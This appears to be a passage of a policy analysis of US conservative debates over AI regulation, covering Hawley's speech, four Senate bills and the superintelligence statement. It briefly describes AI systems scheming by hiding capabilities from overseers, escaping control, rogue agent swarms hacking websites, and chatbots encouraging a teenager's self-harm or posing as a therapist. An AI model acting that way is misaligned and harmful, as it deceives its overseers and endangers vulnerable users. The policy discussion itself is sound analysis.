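Hawley took his main evidence about jobs from the industry he was attacking. He cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, a forecast Amodei of Anthropic had made in May. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) described the trouble the forecast caused for Trump's allies, who were promoting American dominance in AI while warning that AI could cost young and working-class Americans millions of jobs. Hawley also said that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truck drivers, and about twice as many people who drive for companies such as Uber, all out of work "near instantly", but he offered no evidence that it would happen that fast.

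Hawley also argued on moral grounds that a man without work is not free, because he cannot support a family or plan his future. If so, even a generous government payment cannot make up for a lost job. He concluded that only people should drive vehicles, enter into contracts, act as legal agents or advise on critical medical treatment. Michael Toscano, who runs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, suggested that conservatives learn from labour unions, an unusual proposal at a gathering of the American right. A few days later, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson warned a technology conference that replacing lawyers with AI would bring a revolution.

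In a post that August, before Hawley's speech, Sacks had called predictions of mass job loss overhyped because people still had to set a model's goals, prompt it and check its work (Fortune, 2025). The newsletter Faster, Please! responded to the speech by pointing out that the American technology sector had restored the country's ability to reach space and was building models that might help cure diseases. Hawley had anticipated the usual promise that new jobs would replace the old ones, and asked whether they would be "sweeping floors at a data center."

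Miller answered that promise with an argument from the safety movement. He argued that AGI could by definition learn any new job, and would do so faster than a laid-off worker could retrain, so machines would take the new jobs too. Populists and safety advocates share the premise that AI may soon match people at most kinds of work, which Sacks denied. Their remedies hardly overlap, because a law reserving truck driving for humans would not stop AI laboratories from training dangerous models, and a ban on superintelligence would still allow driverless trucks.

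### The power of the companies

Bannon cared most about who holds power. In an interview a few months later for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, he reduced the dispute to the question "Who controls the country?" At NatCon, Hawley argued that every major invention of the past twenty years had moved power from the public to the technology companies, through addictive phones, constant tracking and control over who may speak. He said that AI would add to that power, and that a self-governing people allows no class to rule it. UnHerd (2025) reported his warning of "a new kind of caste system". In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Toscano said that Trump's main adviser on AI represented Big Tech, whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base", a word safety advocates also use to describe AI systems.

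Sacks denied that power was concentrating. In the August post, quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he wrote that five big American companies were competing hard over frontier models, though he allowed that this could change. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the part of the post aimed at safety advocates, whom he called Doomers. He wrote that they had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind. Instead, he argued, the best models scored about the same, the companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths.

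He had used the observation that five companies were competing to answer two fears, and it answers the populists' fear better. As long as the five compete, no single company rules, although Bannon might still object to five rich companies holding that power. The observation is weaker against the fear of losing control of AI. It counts against the prediction that one laboratory would race ahead of the rest, but it doesn't show that each of the five could control what it was building, and hard competition gives each a reason to shorten its safety tests.

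By November, Sacks had turned the charge of concentrated power against AI's critics. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said had a billion dollars behind it. His claim echoed the complaints of 2023 about Open Philanthropy's money, and populists were a natural audience for it.

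Some people who make the argument about power also disagree with safety advocates about remedies. *Silicon Rebellion*, written by the technical head of an AI start-up, criticizes the leading laboratories for warning about AI falling into the wrong hands and then offering themselves as the only safe hands. It calls for models that anyone can run and alter on a laptop. Most safety advocates consider this dangerous for the most capable models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A populist who wants to break the power of a few companies can support government control or wide distribution. Hawley chose government inspection. Bannon, at NatCon, said whom he did not want making the decisions but not how Americans would make them instead.

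### The religious objection

Many religious conservatives object to the attempt itself, because they believe God made human beings in his image and gave them a special place in creation that nothing people build should take. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI described this view to Woolf as a strain of evangelical thinking and called "man's place in the cosmos" the crux of the matter on the right. At NatCon, Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute said in the opening speech that a transhuman conservative was a contradiction in terms. Hawley ended by telling his audience that people are "creatures—not gods".

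Joe Allen, a contributor to Bannon's *War Room* who wrote a book against transhumanism, takes the argument furthest. He told Woolf that building AI was "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". He calls himself a heterodox Christian rather than a fundamentalist, and thinks atheists should also be disturbed by the plan to copy the human mind and then create something greater, a "de facto God".

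Other Christians drew milder conclusions. Miller quoted Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, as saying that AI posed new challenges for the defence of "human dignity, justice, and labor". Those words support Hawley's speech on work better than they support Allen's view, because one can worry about how companies use AI without condemning the attempt to build it. In the same month, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House asking for caution, but said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" rather than slow down. Their position was close to the administration's, with an added ethical condition. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who signed the letter, tells his students that AI may write them an outline but not a manuscript.

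Sankar also accepted part of the religious critique. He told Miller that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in AGI. But he denied that the technology had to reflect its makers' beliefs, and described AI as a tool enterprising Americans could use to get to work and spread their country's values. This was probably the best answer he could give that audience, but it only meets the objection if AI remains a tool, and several companies say they want to build something that surpasses people.

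Allen and the safety advocates can sign the same demand that nobody build superintelligence, as some of them did a month later, but their premises conflict. If engineers learned to build a superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted, cured diseases and never resisted correction, many safety advocates would be delighted, because their movement started among people who hoped for that. Allen would still consider it an idol, and Hawley might see in it the caste system he had warned about.

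After the conference, Miller told other safety advocates that he was agnostic and did not oppose genetic screening of embryos, whereas Bovard had mocked young men on the right who were intrigued by gene-edited babies. One reader of Miller's published speech thought it was disrespectful of him to address religious conservatives as though he shared their fears. Miller replied that he did oppose the kind of transhumanism that welcomes the replacement of humanity, and that safety advocates had been too dismissive of religion to reach religious people.

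### Doubts about the machines and about the allies

Some critics of the companies did not believe the predictions. Roger McNamee, an investor and long-standing critic of Big Tech from outside the MAGA movement, told Woolf that a language model is "a statistical process applied to historical data" and could not threaten human existence unless it caused a revolution by putting everyone out of work. He thinks companies talk about extinction because they need to raise trillions of dollars and so must make their product look revolutionary. A populist who agreed with him could still support rules on chatbots and jobs, but would think a treaty on superintelligence helped OpenAI promote its product.

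Bannon sometimes came close to this view. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025) transcribes his programme of November 6, 2025, on which he called the industry's "boy geniuses" almost entirely incompetent. After a conservative conference that winter, he told Blaze Media that AI was the most important thing ever to happen to the human species and that its makers were "summoning the demon". The two claims are compatible, because he exempted "a very narrow area of tech" from the charge of incompetence, and a safety advocate would worry about people who are good at building a machine and bad at judging anything else. But his contempt for the builders came from an old political quarrel, and he did not explain why he believed their account of what they could build.

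Safety advocates disagreed about whether such partners would last. In a LessWrong discussion of Nguyen's report, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, one commenter predicted that a single AI with right-wing opinions would satisfy most of the objectors. He also thought the movement too loyal to Trump to hold a position against him. Miller asked how many MAGA supporters the commenter had talked to. The reaction to Grok, Musk's chatbot, is some evidence for Miller's side. Ball told Nguyen that social conservatives had trusted Grok more than other models until Musk released sexual chatbot characters, which lost him their goodwill. A politically friendly AI had therefore failed to satisfy them, though their objection was about sexual morality, not loss of control. The point about Trump was harder to answer in September 2025, because he had stayed silent during the fight over the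 moratorium and his supporters had not yet had to choose between him and their position on AI.

### A chatbot and a cyberattack

Two cases show how much the arguments differ in the laws they lead to. In the first, a chatbot draws a lonely 15-year-old into months of conversation and encourages him to harm himself. In the second, a company is about to release a model that can break into the computers of a hospital or an electricity grid without human help.

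The conservative arguments support many responses to the first case. Someone moved by Raine's testimony would require age checks and standards for how a chatbot talks to minors, and would let the parents sue. Someone worried about corporate power would also repeal Section 230 and ban contract terms that hide evidence. Hawley's rule that only humans should advise on critical medical treatment might stop the chatbot from acting as a therapist. Allen's premises imply that it is wrong for a machine to pose as a friend even when its advice is good, which could justify banning artificial companions for adults too. The argument about loss of control supports fewer responses. A safety advocate would want the company to report the incident as a sign that it had not foreseen its model's behaviour, but a law covering only frontier models might not apply, because a small, outdated model could do the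 same harm.

In the second case, age checks are useless, and a right to sue helps only after the hospital's systems have failed. The argument about work would at most justify making companies report the security staff the model replaced. The religious objection barely applies to a program for breaking into computers, unless one sees the program as a step towards superintelligence. Those who fear corporate power face the choice described above between asking the government to take charge of the model and insisting that everyone have it, which would give it to the attackers too.

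A safety advocate would want an AI company to test its model before release, guard it against theft, and submit to a regulator who could refuse permission. Conservatives concerned with national security might well agree. But in January 2026 a White House correspondent told Steve Bannon that these conservatives and the populists, who were concerned with jobs and manufacturing, formed separate coalitions, though both opposed the accelerationists (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

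The tech right could tolerate a narrow law for the first case but objected to any permission system for the second. Sacks was still objecting in August 2026, when he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

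Only one proposal in Hawley's speech would have covered the second case. He wanted the government to inspect "all of these frontier AI systems" to understand what the companies planned to build and deploy, but he did not say whether an inspector could stop a release. He and Blumenthal put the idea into a bill before the end of the month.

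## Senate bills from September 2025: risk evaluation, chatbots, liability and jobs

Between September 29 and November 5, 2025, Hawley sponsored or cosponsored four Senate bills on AI, each with a Democrat as his main partner. The bills turned several proposals from his NatCon speech into legal text, though none included his idea of reserving most jobs for people. Only the Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced with Blumenthal, targeted the most powerful models.

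### The Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. If engineers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computation, it could fall outside the law until Congress changed the definition.

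A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The duties begin when a company takes steps to start the training run. They also apply to a small firm that substantially modifies a huge model another developer has released for free, though the bill does not define "substantially".

Each covered developer would have to join a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the Energy Department would have to set up within 90 days. On request, the developer would have to hand over the system's code, its training data, details of how it was built, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights can run the model, so they are among a company's most valuable secrets. The department also runs the nuclear weapons design laboratories, where staff are used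 to classified work.

The programme's staff would run classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Teams posing as skilled attackers would try to get round its safeguards, with independent assessors taking part where feasible, and the developer would receive a formal report of the risks. The definition of an incident combines the concerns of both partners. It covers loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, use of a model as a weapon by a foreign enemy, and scheming, in which a model deceives the people in charge, for example by hiding what it can do. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which is closer to Hawley's speech. Testers can't measure a model's effect on employment in a laboratory, as they can its ability to help someone attack a power station.

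Hawley had not mentioned loss of control in that speech, but the bill he introduced 25 days later defines it in seven ways. It is unclear from the text whether he, Blumenthal or their staff supplied the definition. It is very broad, covering any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer. Unless the department rated cases by seriousness, its figures on loss of control could mix trivial faults with alarming ones.

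The bill also defines artificial superintelligence, in one respect more narrowly than most people do. The system must match or exceed people across most domains and act autonomously for long stretches. It must also be potentially able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". A superhuman machine that reliably obeyed its makers would therefore not count. This definition fits the safety advocates' fear better than it fits Joe Allen's religious objection.

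The department would give Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. In the plan, the department would have to summarise the test results and recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. It would also have to outline ways of monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest whether the work needed a new agency or more money. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would develop options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

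The bill provides no new money for any of this, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes. The review adds that the department would have no formal power to regulate developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is still a regulatory scheme and is "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". Hawley and Blumenthal would probably not dispute this prediction, because the 360-day plan is meant to prepare permanent rules.

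### What refusal would cost

Suppose the bill has become law and a company has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, twice the threshold. The Energy Department opens its programme on day 90 and asks for the model's weights on day 100, but the company refuses to take part. The company breaks the law from that day, even if it has released nothing, because taking part is itself a duty. The fine is at least $1 million per day, so if the company releases the model on day 130, it already owes at least $30 million.

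The release also breaks a rule that forbids anyone who has not complied with the programme to deploy a covered system. The penalty clause covers both rules, but it is unclear whether breaking both on the same day costs one million dollars or two. By day 465, after a full year of refusal, the company would owe at least $365 million if the two penalties are not added together, or at least $700 million if they are, because the release adds 335 days of violations. If the company held out until the programme expired, the lower minimum would come to nearly $2.5 billion.

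The bill sets no maximum, so the fines could be higher. But it does not name an official to bring the case or mention court orders to halt a release, whereas the chatbot bill lets the Attorney General seek such orders. A very rich company might decide to pay the fines, although it would still be breaking the law and a court might order it to stop even if the bill doesn't mention that power.

The bill makes release depend on taking part in the programme and handing over what the department asks for, not on the test results. A company that cooperates could therefore release a model even if testers reported that it could break into a hospital's computers without human help. Hawley's speech had left open whether a government inspector could stop a release, and under this bill the inspector could not. The senators' 2023 framework put licensing first, but their 2025 bill left it for the department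 to recommend after a year of testing.

That may have been a sensible retreat. A government that has never tested these systems at scale doesn't know what standard they should have to meet, and the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence. But for someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years, the bill offers information, and it would delay only companies that refuse to cooperate.

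The bill also defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to a model. A model that the company uses only internally would be subject to testing, but the bar on deployment would not apply to it.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *GUARD Act* (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue) in October 2025 with one other Republican, Katie Britt of Alabama, and three Democrats. In its first form, the bill covered nearly every chatbot that could hold an open-ended conversation. It would have required operators to make every user open an account and prove their age with identification or another reliable check, and to freeze existing accounts until their owners did so. Users under 18 could have kept using ordinary chatbots but not AI companions, which the bill defined as chatbots with human-like responses designed to encourage simulated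 friendship, emotional interaction or therapy.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the bill would force countless companies to collect sensitive identity data, chill online speech and cut teenagers off from tools they use every day. It also objected that the bill barred minors from AI companions without giving parents a choice. The EFF was right that the bill would cover search assistants and general chatbots. Its warning that the bill would also cover customer-service bots was probably too strong, since the text exempted chatbots that could answer only within a narrow purpose.

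On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's text with Hawley's own amendment. The amended *GUARD Act* (2026) requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions. It defines these as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and that also keep expressing affection, draw emotional disclosures from the user, or present themselves as a character or a sentient being. Companies may rely on age information that a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system already holds. The bill bars them from hiring an age-checking firm based in or closely tied to a "covered nation", a legal category that includes China and Russia.

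The amendment also rewrote the criminal offences, which still apply to all chatbots. The original made it a crime to offer a chatbot while recklessly disregarding a risk that it would solicit sexual conduct from minors. The new version applies only if the chatbot actually engages minors in sexual conduct or describes it to them erotically. The offence on suicide and self-harm originally protected users of any age, but now applies only when a chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors. Hawley dropped the reminder every 30 minutes that the user was talking to a machine, but kept the one at the start of each conversation. He also dropped the Attorney General's power to issue subpoenas under the bill and barred regulations that went beyond its terms, but raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 for each offence.

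The narrower definition would cover the chatbots in one of the two best-known deaths but may not cover the one in the other. Sewell Setzer, Megan Garcia's son, died after talking to chatbots that, by her account, groomed him sexually and claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. A persistent character of that kind falls within the definition, and the bill forbids any chatbot to pose as a therapist. In Adam Raine's case, Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* repeats his family's account that he began using ChatGPT for homework and that it gradually became a confidant. A company that sells a general assistant may not know in advance which conversations will turn it into a companion under the law. It would have to either check everyone's age, as the original bill required, or train the model not to act as a companion. The criminal offence might still apply to a case like Adam's, because it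 covers every chatbot, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew or recklessly disregarded what its product was doing.

The amendment did not satisfy the bill's organised opponents. The EFF conceded that the amendment had met some of the broadest concerns, but said the bill still created serious problems for privacy, speech and parental choice. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, urged the committee to reject the bill on similar grounds and warned that collecting identification on a large scale would harm innovation. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, supported the bill because it thought the penalties were strong enough to deter companies. *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, an appeal by a federation of women's clubs, called the bill a "measured, necessary step". The parents who had lost children came to the committee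 meeting. Hawley told Fox News that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry".

The committee approved the amended bill 22–0. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), two senators voted for it despite doubts. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, worried about the security of data from age checks. Cruz said the bill needed revision, and two or three days earlier he had introduced a competing bill built around family accounts that parents manage. Like the 99–1 vote the year before, this vote overstates the agreement among senators, few of whom would want to oppose such a bill in front of bereaved parents.

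On the same day, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version. The findings in the House *GUARD Act* (2026) keep the original Senate wording about chatbots in general, which Hawley's amendment had narrowed to companions. Moore's office said it was trying to get the House Judiciary Committee to consider the bill, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. The Senate committee formally reported its version on May 11, and in early September 2026 that bill was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate.

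### The AI LEAD Act

Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) with Hawley as his cosponsor. It would treat AI systems as products and give people they harm a right to sue in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared this to parents' right to sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. Durbin had previewed the bill at the hearing where Matthew Raine and the other parents testified.

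A claimant could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about it. To prove careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative. For a chatbot, that might mean ending a conversation about suicide or directing the user to help. The bill would also impose strict liability for a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care".

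The Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could all sue within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. For a child, the four years would not begin until age 18. Companies could not use contracts or terms of service to waive these rights or dictate where disputes are heard. This would give Raine part of what he had asked for when he objected to fine print. A business that used someone else's model would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the model. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. States could enact stronger protections.

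The bill's definition of a system's design helps safety advocates, though its sponsors did not advertise this. The definition includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not easily argue that it had never designed the behaviour that did the damage. The bill also goes further than the Center for AI Policy had asked in 2023, because its strict liability applies to harm of any size. Lawsuits offer limited protection against the disasters that worry these advocates most, since a company cannot pay for damage larger than its assets, and after a large enough disaster there may be nobody left to sue.

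Two features of the bill could draw opposition. Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses statistical or computational methods to help make a prediction or decision, including the route planner in a navigation app. The bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even when the harm came earlier, which lawyers writing in the National Law Review said raised concerns about fairness and due process. A parent who had not yet sued over a death in 2025 could use the new law, but the Raines could not use it in their existing case.

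In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, Durbin argued for the bill by saying that Big Tech's time to police itself was over. In June 2026, the tracker wtfvote.us showed no action on the bill beyond referral to the Judiciary Committee. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that on September 30, 2026, Hawley proposed a new plan to make companies liable for reckless design of AI agents.

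### Reporting job losses

Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democrat, joined Hawley on the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), introduced on November 5. It is the mildest of the four bills. Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would state how many people they had laid off because AI had taken over their work, and how many people they had hired, were retraining, or had decided not to replace because of AI. The department would have 180 days to decide which large private companies must also report. It would publish the figures within 60 days of each quarter's end and analyse the net effect on jobs twice a year.

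For example, a listed insurance company might put a chatbot on its telephone lines, hire six engineers to run it, dismiss 150 call-centre workers and leave another 50 posts empty when people resign. Under the bill, it would have to report the hires, the layoffs and the unfilled posts, but it could keep the chatbot and would owe the dismissed workers nothing.

The figures would depend on companies' honesty, because they would have to report only job effects "substantially due" to AI. If a company blamed a reorganisation instead, the government could do little about it, as the bill contains no penalty for a false or missing report. Companies could also overstate AI's role, since an executive who wants to impress investors may blame AI for job cuts caused by falling sales.

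Hawley nevertheless gave a reason for the bill that both sides in the dispute over jobs could accept. Senator Warner's office (2025) quoted him as saying that AI was already replacing American workers and that Americans needed "an accurate understanding" of its effect. Sacks thought such fears were overhyped, and quarterly figures would make it possible to check his claim as well as Hawley's. Warner said the information would help make sure that AI created opportunities instead of leaving workers behind. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* still listed it there in June 2026.

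### The request for a vote in September 2026

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their Risk Evaluation Act, although of their bills it was the GUARD Act that had cleared a committee. In their letter, which Solender (2026) reported on September 15 in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites that summer. They argued that industry-led testing was not enough.

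The Risk Evaluation Act had gone to Cruz's Commerce Committee. When the letter reached the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating their own legislation, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). In the version under discussion, the Commerce Department could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering letting the government block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. Hawley's bill would not grant that power. Their draft would also stop states from enforcing some of their own laws on AI risks, which the Risk Evaluation Act would not do.

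On September 16 a group of organisations wrote to Thune and Schumer, the Senate's two party leaders, asking that any framework include, at minimum, binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and that it not weaken state laws. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, as well as the Institute for Family Studies, where Michael Toscano works (ARI 2026). They did not mention any of Hawley's four bills. Their requests go further than the Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Energy Department would recommend standards but not impose them.

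Both proposals faced obstacles. Solender reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the election. Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax, and told reporters that existing law was enough. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to his opposition. Any of the four bills that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

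### Republican support beyond Hawley

Cosponsor counts differ sharply among the four bills, but they are a rough measure of support, since a senator can cosponsor a bill without giving anything up and can vote for one without cosponsoring it. The table gives the latest available count for each bill. For the AI LEAD Act, it treats Hawley as a sponsor rather than a cosponsor, because he effectively was one.

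| Bill | Subject | Committee | Other Republican senators | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Testing of frontier models | Commerce | 0 (November 2025) | Sponsors asked for a floor vote, September 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Companion chatbots and minors | Judiciary | 6 (May 2026) | Approved 22–0; awaiting a floor vote, September 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability | Judiciary | 0 (September 2025) | No action after referral, June 2026 |
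| Job Impacts Clarity Act | Reporting of AI layoffs | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | 0 (November 2025) | In committee, June 2026 |

AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists Blumenthal as the Risk Evaluation Act's only cosponsor. The committee's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* lists six Republican cosponsors of the GUARD Act: Britt, Blackburn, Mike Lee of Utah, James Lankford of Oklahoma, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Several of them are conventional conservatives with no part in Bannon's campaign against the AI industry. The bill also had 13 Democratic cosponsors.

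Other Republicans also sponsored chatbot bills. John Curtis of Utah introduced one with the Democrat Adam Schiff in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Jon Husted of Ohio introduced another with Andy Kim of New Jersey in July, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported. Including Cruz, Hawley and Hawley's six cosponsors, at least ten of the 53 Republican senators have sponsored or cosponsored a bill about children and chatbots.

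A bill's committee affected its progress, as well as its subject. Hawley sits on the Judiciary Committee, while the Risk Evaluation Act depended on Cruz, who had fought Hawley over state laws. But the AI LEAD Act went to the same friendly committee as the GUARD Act, was sponsored by that committee's senior Democrat and drew on the same parents' testimony, and it got no vote. Protecting children was therefore not enough to advance a bill. The GUARD Act forbids a particular kind of product to minors, and Hawley narrowed it before asking for a vote. The AI LEAD Act would expose nearly every software company to lawsuits, which is much harder for Republicans to support.

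Republicans who wanted new rules for frontier models mostly backed bills other than Hawley's. Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined the Democrat Ted Lieu on a House bill requiring a human-operated kill switch, and Jay Obernolte of California co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. In the Senate, Thune and Cruz preferred their own draft. Warner, who had worked with Hawley on jobs, introduced a separate bill on AI risk with two other Democrats and no Republican, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. By September 2026 many Republicans had accepted that Congress might have to regulate advanced AI, but the bill Hawley had written to do so a year earlier had no known Republican cosponsor.

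## October 2025 to March 2026: the superintelligence statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

On October 22, 2025, about three weeks after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, the Future of Life Institute published its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bannon and several of the world's most cited AI scientists signed it. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must give it "strong" buy-in. A short introduction lists the feared harms, from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction.

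More than 15,000 people had signed by that evening and almost 65,000 by about the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The number then grew slowly, reaching 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

### The conservative signatories

Besides Bannon, the conservative signatories included Glenn Beck, the radio host who founded Blaze Media, and two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network also signed. Other signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety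 called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The institute wanted Bannon and Beck for their audiences. In the Associated Press report *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, O'Brien (2025) describes their inclusion as an attempt to appeal to Trump's MAGA movement while White House staff were trying to loosen limits on AI. The two broadcasters attracted press attention at least, and Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) named them before Hinton and Bengio. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at MIT, also wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers, but did not expect them to sign.

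Bannon's own reasons are less clear. O'Brien does not quote him, and neither does the institute's launch release, which Hardin (2026) reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* with comments from many other signatories.

Tegmark came on Beck's programme on the day of the launch. In the rush transcript of Glenn Beck's *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, Beck says that he disagrees with many of his fellow signatories about almost everything, but signed because losing control of the technology would be "the end of humanity", with AI becoming "a master and not a tool". That is very close to the safety advocates' argument. He also said that Altman believed he was creating God, which is nearer to the religious objection that Joe Allen and others had raised in September.

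Tegmark had clearly considered his audience. He read from an old blog post in which Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants, and asked who had consulted Beck's listeners about merging with machines. When Beck asked about China, Tegmark said he had no objection to a race for economic and military dominance, but he called the race to build superintelligence first a "suicide race". He argued that the Chinese Communist Party would avoid it because the party likes control too much to hand it to a machine. Beck accepted this at once. Miller had made much the same argument at NatCon, and it suited listeners who distrusted Beijing.

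He also offered two precedents, neither quite accurate, to show that governments can stop a profitable technology. He said that China had jailed a scientist for human cloning, but the scientist, He Jiankui, had edited the genes of embryos. According to the transcript, Tegmark also blamed a drug, its name garbled but evidently thalidomide, for more than 100,000 American babies being born without limbs. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, and few in the United States because a federal reviewer had held up its approval. The true history is better evidence for a safety advocate, since it shows a regulator stopping a dangerous product before release.

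### What a signature commits someone to

Signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Bengio wrote about what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary".

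The phrase "not lifted before" allows all three to sign. It sets conditions for ending the prohibition but does not require the prohibition to end once they are met. Russell could support lifting it as soon as both conditions were met, while Moore could still oppose lifting it.

Suppose the US government announces that it will build a superintelligence in a guarded laboratory and publishes a report in which 40 scientists conclude that the system will be safe and controllable. Suppose also that polls find 30 per cent of Americans in favour and 55 per cent against.

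The first condition, a broad scientific consensus, seems unlikely to be met. Forty scientists selected by the government are not a broad consensus, and nobody outside the project could check their work if the design were secret. The statement also requires agreement that development "will be done" safely. Scientists might accept that a safe method exists and still doubt that this project, under pressure to finish, would follow it.

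Judged by those polls, the second condition is not met. The government could answer that voters elected it and Congress funded the laboratory, and the statement doesn't specify whether buy-in means a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress, or what level of support counts as "strong". But the two conditions are joined by "and", so on the ordinary reading a signatory has to oppose the project, even a scientist who is convinced that it is safe.

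If the president campaigned for the project and support rose to 65 per cent, a safety advocate would still object while the science was unsettled. A populist whose main complaint was that a few executives were deciding for everyone might think the country had now decided, particularly if the president was Trump. The partners would then disagree over the same sentence.

The institute named no court, agency or treaty body to judge any of this, so in practice the government would judge its own project while tens of thousands of signatories reached their own conclusions. It is also a little uncertain what the ban covers. The statement's introduction defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the definition in the launch release is "most", a threshold a company would cross sooner. A model that could only break into hospital computers would meet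 neither definition.

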